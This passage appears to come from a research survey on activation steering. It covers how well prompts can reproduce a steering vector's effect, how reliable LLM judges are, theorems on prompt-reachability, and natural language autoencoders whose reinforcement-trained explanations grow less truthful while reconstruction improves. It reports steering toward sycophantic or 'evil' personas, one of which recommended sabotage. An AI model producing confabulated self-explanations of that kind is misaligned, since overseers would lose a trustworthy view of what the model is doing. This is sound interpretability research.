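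Diallo and colleagues collected more than 7,000 ratings, but none of prompted text. Their data show how much readers differ. For five of the emotions, a single reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43, where 1 means perfect consistency, while the average of ten readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.71 to 0.87. For surprise, even the ten-reader average reached only 0.28. A round-trip study with one reader per answer could easily miss a real difference in tone.

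In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025), 14 people planned meals, trips and gifts with an ordinary chatbot and with three chatbots that used steering vectors. Their ratings for satisfaction, control and willingness to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Yet the correlation between what people said they preferred and what the chatbot recommended was 0.44 with steering and 0.11 with prompting alone. The ratings were therefore too coarse, or the group too small, to show a difference that was visible in the text. The participants wrote their own prompts, so nobody had tried to match the prompts to the vectors.

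### Language models as judges

A language model can do the same comparisons much more cheaply. An early method, intervention scoring, comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They added feature directions to a model's activations while it continued short passages. A second model, the scorer, then read each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and they recorded the probability that it gave to a description z of the feature. The score is

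S = average ln p(z | steered text) − average ln p(z | unsteered text)

If the scorer gives "fear" a probability of 0.02 after a steered text and 0.005 after an unsteered one, that pair contributes ln 4, or 1.39. Paulo and colleagues compared features only at equal strength, measured by KL divergence from the unsteered model. A very strong intervention can make the model write the same words every time, and such output is easy to describe but uninteresting. As a control, they shuffled the descriptions among the features, and the real descriptions scored higher than the shuffled ones.

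Like the fit scores of Hiramatsu and colleagues, intervention scoring never uses the description as a prompt and can't reveal effects that the description leaves out. For a round trip, the experimenter could compute the same average for prompted text and check whether it equals the average for steered text. But the prompted answers may repeat words from the instruction. An answer that begins "To put it evasively" would make the description "evasive" more probable even if the answer wasn't evasive.

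Another option is to ask a judge how similar two answers are. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, wanted to know whether a feature of one model had a counterpart in another. They used a trained linear map to translate the feature's direction into the second model's activations, then steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the resulting behavior from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The same scale could be used to compare steered with prompted answers, but the judge would also need to rate pairs of steered answers and pairs of steered and baseline answers, to show which scores count as high or low.

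Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of the ratings by hand, which is too few to rule out a fair number of errors. Even if a judge makes no mistakes in 25 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 11 percent.

Ratings on a scale may also be too coarse for subtle effects. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), a judge that scored answers from 0 to 10 found almost no relation between steering strength and the values expressed. When the judge compared answers in pairs, one side won 55 to 65 percent of the time. But almost half of all comparisons were ties, which can mean either that the answers are equivalent or that the judge can't see the difference. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the difference in length stayed below 0.28. The paper concludes that length is not a confound, but length could still account for up to 8 percent of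 the variation in the verdicts.

The choice of judge can change the results a lot. *Where Steering Signals Come From* first used Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether steered answers showed the intended behavior and were readable. For one type of vector in a Llama model, the success rate was 33.8 percent. When Gemma-3-27B judged the outputs by the same criteria, the rate was 87.9 percent. The main pattern held, since the same vectors did worst under both judges.

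Smaller differences did not always appear under both judges. For vectors in a Qwen model, two ways of collecting the activations were 8.5 points apart under the first judge, at 64.0 and 55.5 percent, but only 0.5 points apart under the second. A judge that accepts nearly every answer could hide a gap between steered and prompted answers in the same way. The same judge should therefore score both sets of answers, and a second judge from another model family should repeat the comparison. If the gap appears under only one judge, people need to read the answers on which the two disagree.

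## Differences between prompting and steering that no description can remove

Even if a recovered description covers everything a steering vector does to the answers, and the plug-in instruction words it well, the prompted outputs may differ from the steered ones. This is because the instruction acts through text that the model reads, while the vector changes the activations directly. An experimenter needs to know how large such differences can be before blaming a remaining difference on the description.

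### How each one reaches the answer

An instruction reaches the answer through attention. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which work side by side. From the activation at each token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each token a weight, and then averages the values using these weights. With q for the current query, kⱼ and uⱼ for the key and value of token j, and d for the length of the keys,

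wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σ wⱼuⱼ / Σ wⱼ

An instruction adds tokens to the attention sums, and their influence depends on the query. When the model is about to start a sentence, its query may match the key of "gloomily" well. Halfway through a long word, the next token is mostly determined, and the match may be poor. A steering vector applied at every token directly adds the same αv whatever the model is writing, though it also has indirect effects through attention, since later tokens use keys and values computed from shifted activations.

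### Where prompts act

When Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, they computed the difference at each token t of the same answer:

Δ(t) = h(t, with the instruction) − h(t, without it)

An instruction would act exactly like a constant steering vector if all these differences had the same direction and length. But their lengths varied, with large differences at the punctuation between sentences and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery.

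To see how well steering imitates a prompt, they computed a relative error:

error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

The error is 0 when steering imitates the prompt perfectly and 1 when the model is left alone. At the layer where it was applied, a constant vector had an error above 1, so doing nothing would have been closer to the prompt's effect. In later layers the error fell below 1, which suggests that the model partly moved the vector's effect to the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

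They then let the strength vary with the token:

h becomes h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The parameters v, w and b were trained to make the steered activations imitate the prompted ones. On a small Llama model, at the coherence level of the prompted answers, a difference-of-means vector scored an average of 28.9 out of 100 across three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), while the prompt scored 91.5. A constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 57.4, and letting its strength vary raised this to 66.8. Variation in strength therefore explains only part of the gap. Training a separate constant vector for every layer raised the score to 95.8, so constant steering can match a prompt on a trait score even though it changes activations at tokens where the prompt does not.

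Equivalent instructions also produce different activations. Heyman and Vandeputte used five instructions for the same trait as a reference. From layer 10 onward, their best steering imitation of a prompt produced activations closer to the original prompt's than an equivalent instruction did. That imitation steered every layer with varying strength. An ordinary steering vector applied at one layer produces activations much further from the prompt's.

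Some instructions can't be reduced to one direction. For several kinds of formatting instruction, training a vector barely lowered the error. Gemma-2-9B followed such instructions 85.7 percent of the time when prompted and at most 71.9 percent with the trained vectors. Part of this gap arises because a single vector for "divide the answer into sections" can't specify how many sections to use.

These experiments made vectors imitate prompts, but a round-trip test needs a prompt that imitates a vector. This is hard because the vector also acts on tokens where an instruction would have almost no effect. A model steered with a gloom vector might replace a neutral adjective in the middle of a sentence about paint, while a model instructed to be gloomy adds a bleak sentence at the end. The two answers could get the same score for gloom and still be easy to tell apart.

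### When steering one token can replace a prompt token

Prompting and steering can give exactly the same result in a very small case. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves this for a single attention head, with one token added to the prompt and one existing token steered.

Suppose a one-token instruction follows the user's question. For some later query, the last token of the question has weight 2 and value u₁, and the instruction has weight 3 and value u₂. Together they add 2u₁ + 3u₂ to the numerator of the head's output and 5 to the denominator. Steering the last token of the question instead of including the instruction leaves the output the same if that token gets weight 5 and value (2u₁ + 3u₂)/5, because 5 times this value is again 2u₁ + 3u₂.

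Steering therefore has to set the token's value and its weight separately. Moving the token's activation three fifths of the way toward the instruction's activation gives the right value. Correcting the weight then requires a direction z that changes the token's key without changing its value. If W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that turn an activation h into a query, a key and a value, the theorem assumes that some z satisfies

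W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0

Adding the right amount of z brings the weight to 5. The assumption is mild because value vectors have far fewer dimensions than activations, so many directions in activation space leave the value unchanged.

This solution works only for the query it was built for. A later token has a different query, which might give the two original tokens weights 4 and 1, and the steered token would need the value (4u₁ + u₂)/5. Zhu and Zhu show that the match is guaranteed to hold if the query changes at right angles to one or two particular directions. Each additional prompt or steered token can add another such direction. If queries have 128 entries, a match between one prompt token and one steered token leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can change without breaking the match. With a 20-token instruction and 100 steered tokens, as few as 8 may remain.

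If the query leaves this safe region, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the region. In tests on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the error grew with this distance and tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens. These tests add to the proof, which ignores the normalization and word-order information involved in real attention.

The theorem covers one layer and holds every other activation fixed. Zhu and Zhu say explicitly that it doesn't establish that prompting and steering are equivalent when a whole model writes freely. The theorem also constructs a vector to match a given prompt, so it doesn't guarantee that a vector chosen in advance has a matching prompt. However, the vectors they built this way correlated highly with difference-of-means vectors.

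In a second set of experiments, they steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. This often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer, on sentiment and politeness among other tasks. It even influenced how a model formatted its final answer after long reasoning. Brief steering can therefore have a lasting effect, as an instruction does. An experimenter who suspects that continuous steering causes a remaining difference can steer only the first few tokens, adjust the strength, and check whether the steered answers move closer to the prompted ones.

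### Prior belief and evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) proposes that prompts and steering vectors both change a model's belief in a concept. A belief here is a probability, such as the probability that the speaker in a conversation has a narcissistic personality. In this account, steering changes the prior, which is the probability before the model takes the context into account, and examples in the prompt supply evidence.

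The two effects add up if we express the probability p as log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. With N for the number of examples and α for the steering strength,

log-odds = aα + b + γN^c

where a, b, γ and c are numbers that the researchers fit to the model's behavior. Suppose that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 64 examples, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. At α = 2 it needs only 16, so steering has replaced 48 examples.

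To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98.

If the formula holds, enough context can give the same probability as a vector, so prompting and steering need not differ on this one measure. But the evidence is narrow because it comes mostly from yes-or-no answers, averaged over questions, and from one way of building vectors. The formula also fails at high steering strengths. The prompts contained examples of the behavior, while a plug-in instruction describes it in words, and examples and descriptions may not work equally well.

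Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) reply in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the similarity is only superficial. They argue that steering can put a model into internal states that no sequence of examples would produce, so the two methods can't be the same mechanism. But the formula predicts answer probabilities and their objection is about activations, so both may be correct.

### Whether a prompt can produce a steered activation

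An internal state or a behavior is prompt-reachable if some text input can produce it. Mishra and colleagues argue that steered activations are almost never prompt-reachable. Their argument has these premises:

1. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts form a countable set: one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The activations that prompts produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, with gaps between them.
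2. Activations are a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that near any point a Taylor series gives the function exactly. This holds for models built from smooth functions. If such a function is not zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero, and weights drawn at random have no chance of landing there.
3. Two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues had proved this for models with random initial weights, and also that a finite amount of training preserves it.
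4. A difference-of-means vector is a combination of activations, so it too is a real-analytic function of the weights.

The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the ordinary activation of the other:

g(weights) = ‖ordinary activation − steered activation‖²

The function g is real-analytic by the second and fourth premises. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is above zero, so g isn't zero everywhere. The set of weights for which the two activations are equal therefore has measure zero. This holds for each of the countably many pairs of prompts, and a countable union of events with probability zero also has probability zero. So, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activation exactly.

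Someone could still choose a vector that makes the steered activation at one token equal to the activation from a different prompt. Another theorem shows that the activations would almost surely differ again at the next token.

The construction requires that the example prompts behind the vector not all have the same length, and that no position hold the same token in every prompt of a set. Read literally, the token requirement fails for chat models, because their software puts the same markers around every message. The conclusion probably still holds with a slightly different construction, since markers that appear in both sets cancel when the means are subtracted. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, so it doesn't cover the rounding that computers do, though Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a heavily rounded model.

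### Inverting steered activations

They also tried to work backward from activations to prompts, using an algorithm called SipIt. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

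On models steered with a vector for an evil persona, SipIt failed at the first token every time. When it was made to accept the nearest token at each position, even though none matched, it usually returned the user's original question. One question was how to get ahead in a career quickly. The steered model dismissed "mediocre people" and recommended sabotage, but the reconstructed prompt was the plain question, and the model answered it with ordinary advice about goals and skills.

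The failure at the first token is unsurprising. No text comes before that token, so its activation at a given layer depends only on which token it is. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore allows only 100,000 possible activations there, and adding a steering vector will almost certainly produce one that matches none of them.

SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original question. This excludes the prompts used in a round-trip test, which are longer because they put a plug-in instruction before the question. Mishra and colleagues searched for longer prompts by other methods and found none that reproduced the steered activations, but they acknowledge that nobody can search all possible prompts.

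### From activations to behavior

Mishra and colleagues' theorem is about activations, but they sometimes state it as showing that no real prompt exhibits the steered *behavior*, which doesn't follow. For example, the theorem still applies to a vector a billion times shorter than usual, so almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations exactly. Yet the answers will be practically the same as without steering, and the user's question alone is enough to produce them.

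A similar point applies to the third premise. "Answer gloomily" and "Reply gloomily" almost surely produce different activations, but they can still produce the same kind of answer. Many different activations lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities, and with greedy decoding, even different probabilities can give the same text.

A round trip needs only a prompt that comes close enough, and the paper leaves approximate closeness to future work. It did find that steered activations were far from those of any single token that SipIt tried. But a large distance at one layer doesn't determine how much the answers will differ, because later layers may reduce that distance or respond to only part of it.

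*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides evidence on this from two simple tasks. In the first task, Llama was given ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. A shuffled version of the prompt paired the words with the wrong translations. In the second, Qwen had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, again with correct or shuffled examples. The researchers tried to restore the correct answer on the shuffled prompts by steering.

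Their vector was an average of the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. If it worked by recreating the state that correct examples produce, then copying that state into the model should work as well, and so should a vector no longer than the natural difference between the two states. They measured how much each change favored the correct answer over an alternative, as a share of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into the chosen layer and all later ones:

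| Change at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation into the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

The vector that worked was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It moved the models toward the answer that correct examples lead to without recreating the natural state at that layer, so very different activations can favor the same output. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the ratios may be smaller elsewhere.

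### German answers from optimized text

A more direct test is to search for a text that reproduces a vector's effect. Akar (2026) did this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* for a vector that makes models answer in German. Akar built the vector from German and English versions of the same questions and answers.

Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. Akar added the vector to the activations at these tokens, in four layers, and recorded the result as a target. A search program then looked for 20 tokens to append to the question so that the unsteered model's activations at the same places would come as near as possible to the target. With s for the appended text, it minimized

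L(s) = Σ ‖activation with s − target activation‖²

where the sum runs over the four layers and the fixed tokens. The search started from a row of x's. For 250 steps, it tried up to 512 replacements of a single token and kept the best one. Akar tested 30 English questions on each model and used a language detector to check the answers. In a second experiment, the search produced one text for 20 questions together, which Akar then tried on 30 new ones.

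| Model | German answers, separate text for each question | German answers, one text on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | not tested |

On Gemma, the vector produced German answers to 27 of 30 questions, and the optimized texts to 26. The search brought the activations closer to the target but did not reach it, and progress slowed after about 100 steps. So text reproduced the vector's main effect without matching the activations, which the non-surjectivity theorem does not rule out.

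Restricting the prompt to real tokens makes it less effective. Akar also let the program optimize 20 input vectors that did not have to correspond to tokens. With the steering strength halved, these vectors led Gemma to answer 96.7 percent of the questions in German, compared with 53.3 percent for real tokens. When Akar replaced each optimized vector with the nearest real token, Gemma gave no German answers.

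German is an easy case, because a short request for German fully describes the intended effect. The language detector measured only the language of the answers, so the vector and the text could have produced German of very different quality. Akar's vector acted only on a few tokens before the answer, which makes it more like a prompt than a vector acting on every generated token would be. Akar warns that success depends on the concept, so these rates don't predict results for gloom or evasiveness.

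The optimized texts were mostly unreadable strings, and an experimenter could not have recovered them as descriptions. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the finished shared text for Gemma as fluent language, the rate on new questions was 70 percent, but it was 0 percent when a smaller model did the rewriting. So a behavior can be prompt-reachable even if a particular readable version of the prompt fails to produce it. For a round trip, the best optimized text gives a rough idea of what some input can achieve, which can differ from what a truthful description can achieve.

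### Traits, knowledge and damaged answers

How closely prompts and vectors agree also depends on the kind of behavior. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared them on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts had the form "You are [persona description]", followed by a question, and the vectors were differences of means at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are the average trait scores for four of the five groups of behaviors:

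| Behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply facts. Playing Marie Curie requires knowledge of radium and her life. Her name in the prompt lets the model retrieve such facts when a question calls for them, while a fixed vector may mostly change the tone. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, since steering at a different layer might have worked better for public figures.

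If a vector changes only the tone, "answers as Marie Curie" overstates its effect, and a more modest description could fix the mismatch. Steering's damage to answers is harder to put into an instruction. Averaged over all behaviors, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored at least 78.6 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. Some steered answers were repetitive or didn't follow from the question. An experimenter could add "lose track of the question" to the instruction, but a model that obeyed would probably imitate confusion deliberately and make different mistakes from those the vector causes.

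Part of this damage comes from the steering strength, since coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength increased. Steering at a lower strength might therefore produce answers that a prompt can match more closely.

### An instruction that the model can see

A prompted model can refer to its instruction because the instruction is in its context, while a steered model has no such text. For example, a prompted model might begin an answer with "Since you want a gloomy reply", or it can mention the instruction if the user asks why its answers are so gloomy.

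Models without special training usually don't notice a steering vector. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, they reported an added vector in at most 8.1 percent of trials. Detection rates were high only after fine-tuning, and even then the models mainly recognized vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those built by the training method. When other methods produced vectors for the same concepts in very different directions, the detection rate was 9 percent or less. Text could also mislead the fine-tuned models. When the context mentioned one concept and the vector represented another, a fine-tuned Gemma model named the vector's concept in only 70 percent of trials.

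An experimenter can tell the prompted model not to mention its instructions, which removes the most obvious clue. But how the model applies an instruction still depends on the rest of the context. If a model prompted to be gloomy is asked for a cheerful birthday message, it may drop the gloom, while the vector keeps pushing toward it. Shih and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they kept a task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not switch with them, and part of it still favored the old word.

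## Why a good match does not prove that the description is right

Suppose the prompted and steered outputs match as closely as anyone could expect from two such different interventions. Whether the description is then "right" depends on what that means. If a vector makes answers shorter and the recovered description is "brief", someone might be claiming any of these things:

- Giving the model the word "brief" as an instruction causes short answers.
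- A person who reads the word "brief" will expect short answers.
- The vector represents brevity inside the model, rather than something else that leads to short answers, such as the belief that the user is in a hurry.

A round-trip test directly checks only whether the text, used as a prompt, causes the same behavior as the vector. Even with a perfect match, a reader might misunderstand the text, or the vector might represent something other than what the text describes.

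### The word "lack"

Hewitt and colleagues found a description that worked but made little sense to them. They had trained a neologism on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The list included "absence" and "no", which they thought odd but possibly reasonable, and "lack", which seemed further off. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training data averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed 65 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training data ((42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2)).

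The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never seen the neologism. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

The word "lack" led Hewitt and colleagues to propose machine-only synonyms, words that act as synonyms for a model but look unrelated to people. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25 percent of the gap for flattery. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer neologism were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". None of these words is about length, but "Give me an identical answer" closed 57 percent of the gap, equivalent to a drop from 787 words to about 390.

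Few people would read "lack" as "brief". Someone who saw only that word might expect answers that leave out something important, or no answers at all. But this is Hewitt and colleagues' own judgment, which they did not test on readers. Some readers might have guessed that a "lack answer" is a short one.

It is also unclear why the word works. An odd noun is not enough by itself to make a model write less, since "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for single-sentence answers, closed 0 percent of the gap.

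### Natural language autoencoders

In the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, the describing and reconstructing models are both adapted from the model under study. The describing model, called the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only z and computes an estimate ĥ(z) of the original activation. Training minimizes the average of

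‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over many activations, each scaled to length one. The usual way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With h̄ for the average activation,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time.

This objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised stage, in which Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn the guesses back into activations.

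The verbalizer then learns through reinforcement learning. It receives a higher reward when its explanations give the reconstructor a smaller error, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from its initial style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations.

There is good evidence that the explanations become more informative during this stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores improved in all five, though sometimes only a little. On classification questions, for example, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

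The explanations also seem to work through their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

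Even so, many of the explanations' claims about the text were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

### Better reconstruction with less accurate explanations

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, got worse results with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on it with Anthropic's code, then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the NLA's explanations of 1,000 texts into claims and score how true each claim was of the text. They call a true claim "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing the model's computation. Plausibility fell from 21 percent before reinforcement learning to 7.6 percent after it, although the finished NLA had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70.

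A second NLA was then trained from a deliberately bad start, with Claude writing guesses that were supposed to be entirely false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the normal NLA's, but only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible. Reconstruction quality was therefore nearly the same for both, even though the normal NLA made about ten times as many true claims.

One possible reason is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a small part of the explanation. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of each guess, which deals with the final token, the FVE was still 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn to use them as clues.

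Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. In one experiment, every initial guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training iterations, probably because it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor.

These experiments used 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration, and only one model, a fairly old one with 7 billion parameters. The claims made by Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were also far more accurate than those made by the Qwen NLAs. According to figures that Zhang and Turner quote, 64 percent of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28 percent of those about particular people or things and 24 percent of those about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen NLAs.

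The problem extends beyond one small experiment. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated Anthropic's training on three open models. In all three, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The text contradicted or failed to support 78 to 84 percent of the claims in the finished NLAs' explanations. But the explanations also became more useful. A judge model that saw only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

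Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not seem to have replied to Zhang and Turner directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply, because Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can hurt. For instance, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written, even as the reconstruction reward kept rising. Rewarding verifiably true claims and penalizing false ones during a final 50 iterations made the claims substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

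### What carries over when the test compares behavior

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. They imagine an explanation that says an activation occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the mention of those words, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

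A behavioral round trip has the same weakness. Suppose the description is "The model answers gloomily because it has lost faith in the user", and the prompted answers match the steered ones. The word "gloomily" might produce the whole match. To check, the experimenter can delete one part of the prompt at a time and repeat the comparison. If deleting the reason doesn't change the answers, the match is no evidence that the reason was correct.

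False claims about what the answers contain are easier to catch in a behavioral test than in a reconstruction test. A reconstructor can learn to ignore an invented detail in an explanation, or even to use it as a clue. But if an instruction wrongly calls for references to medieval kings, an ordinary model given that instruction will probably mention kings when the steered answers don't.

The ordinary model was not trained on the describer's texts, but it may still share associations with the describer that people don't have, especially if the two are the same model. Gemma, for example, both suggested the word "lack" and followed it.

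Selecting descriptions by how well they match can bring back some of the problem with NLAs. If an experimenter generates a thousand descriptions and keeps the one that matches best, or trains a describer to maximize the match, the resulting description is chosen for its match, whether or not it is true. The risk is lower when the experimenter checks a single description written in advance.

How much a good match proves also depends on which alternatives the description beat. Denamganaï tested this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) by giving competing explanations to the reconstructor of a released natural language autoencoder. The explanation written for an activation led to a closer reconstruction than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the competitor was a fluent rewrite of the same explanation with one false claim, the original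 led to the closer reconstruction only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that difference from 50 percent could easily be chance.

The description "gloomy and evasive" may match the steered answers much better than descriptions of unrelated vectors do, but no better than "gloomy and vague" or "gloomy and terse". An experimenter should therefore write a few close rivals, each with one detail changed, and run them through the same test. If a rival matches the steered answers equally well, the test gives no reason to prefer the original detail.

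### Descriptions of continuous prompts

Older work on continuous prompts shows that an input's effect on a model can be only loosely connected to its readable meaning. A continuous prompt is a sequence of input vectors that researchers train to make a model perform a task. These vectors, like the ones Akar optimized, don't have to correspond to real tokens.

A continuous prompt, which is made of vectors rather than words, can perform well even when replacing each vector with a nearby token produces text that is arbitrary or even contradicts the task. For example, a prompt that makes a model classify movie reviews might turn into words about something unrelated. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) credits this finding to Khashabi and colleagues (2022).

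Ramati and colleagues got much better descriptions by having the model describe the continuous prompt as a whole. They ran the model on the prompt and saved the activations. In a second run, they gave the model several examples of task descriptions followed by placeholder tokens, and replaced the placeholders' activations with the saved ones. The model then generated a description, such as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

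One experiment used two Llama models on tasks such as classifying news articles by topic. A description's score depended on how many of the task's category names it contained and how many words it shared with reference descriptions. Prompts that performed the task better generally produced more accurate descriptions.

However, these descriptions were not always good replacements for the prompts. Ramati and colleagues note that, unlike the continuous prompts, the descriptions don't necessarily make the model answer with one of the category names. An accurate description can therefore do badly in a round trip, even though an obscure word like "lack" does well.

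They also checked some descriptions without using them as instructions. They trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges how two sentences are related. In SNLI, certain words happen to appear more often with certain answers. When a prompt's description included one of these words, the model tended to overuse the associated answer on examples containing that word. On average, it did not do so when the description lacked the word. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the descriptions revealed something about how the prompts worked that the name of the task would not have.

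### Several descriptions of the same behavior

A set of questions may also be too narrow to show which of two readable descriptions is better. Suppose an experimenter tests a vector on requests for advice, such as whether to repaint a kitchen or change jobs. The steered answers are bleak and discouraging. One describer writes "answers gloomily", and another writes "talks users out of their plans". With 100 answers per condition, the average gloom scores might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

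| Questions | Baseline | Steered | "Answer gloomily" | "Talk the user out of their plans" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 10 | 62 | 60 | 63 |
| Questions about facts | 7 | 55 | 53 | 9 |

On requests for advice, the instruction to answer gloomily and the instruction to talk the user out of their plan both match the steered model to within the noise floor. The two instructions produce different answers to factual questions, because someone who asks for the boiling point of water has no plan to be talked out of. The steered model is gloomy on those questions too, so "answers gloomily" is the better description.

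The experimenter needs questions on which the two descriptions make different predictions. A thousand more requests for advice would make the averages more precise, but both instructions would probably still match. One way to find suitable questions is to run the unsteered model on a large and varied set, once with each instruction, and keep those on which the two sets of answers differ most. The steered model then answers only these questions. Because the experimenter chose them without seeing any steered answers, the choice can't favor either description.

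Two descriptions may both be true, so the experimenter may not need to choose between them. For example, "gloomy" and "rarely uses exclamation marks" can describe the same answers, and the experimenter can combine them if both matter.

Other pairs of descriptions will produce nearly the same answers to any question when used as prompts. Šekrst and Geld give the example of "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", which both refer to Texas. A model told to write about either one would produce nearly the same essay. But if a model has just worked out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only "the state where Dallas is" suggests how it got from Dallas to Austin.

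### Readers, other models and changes inside the model

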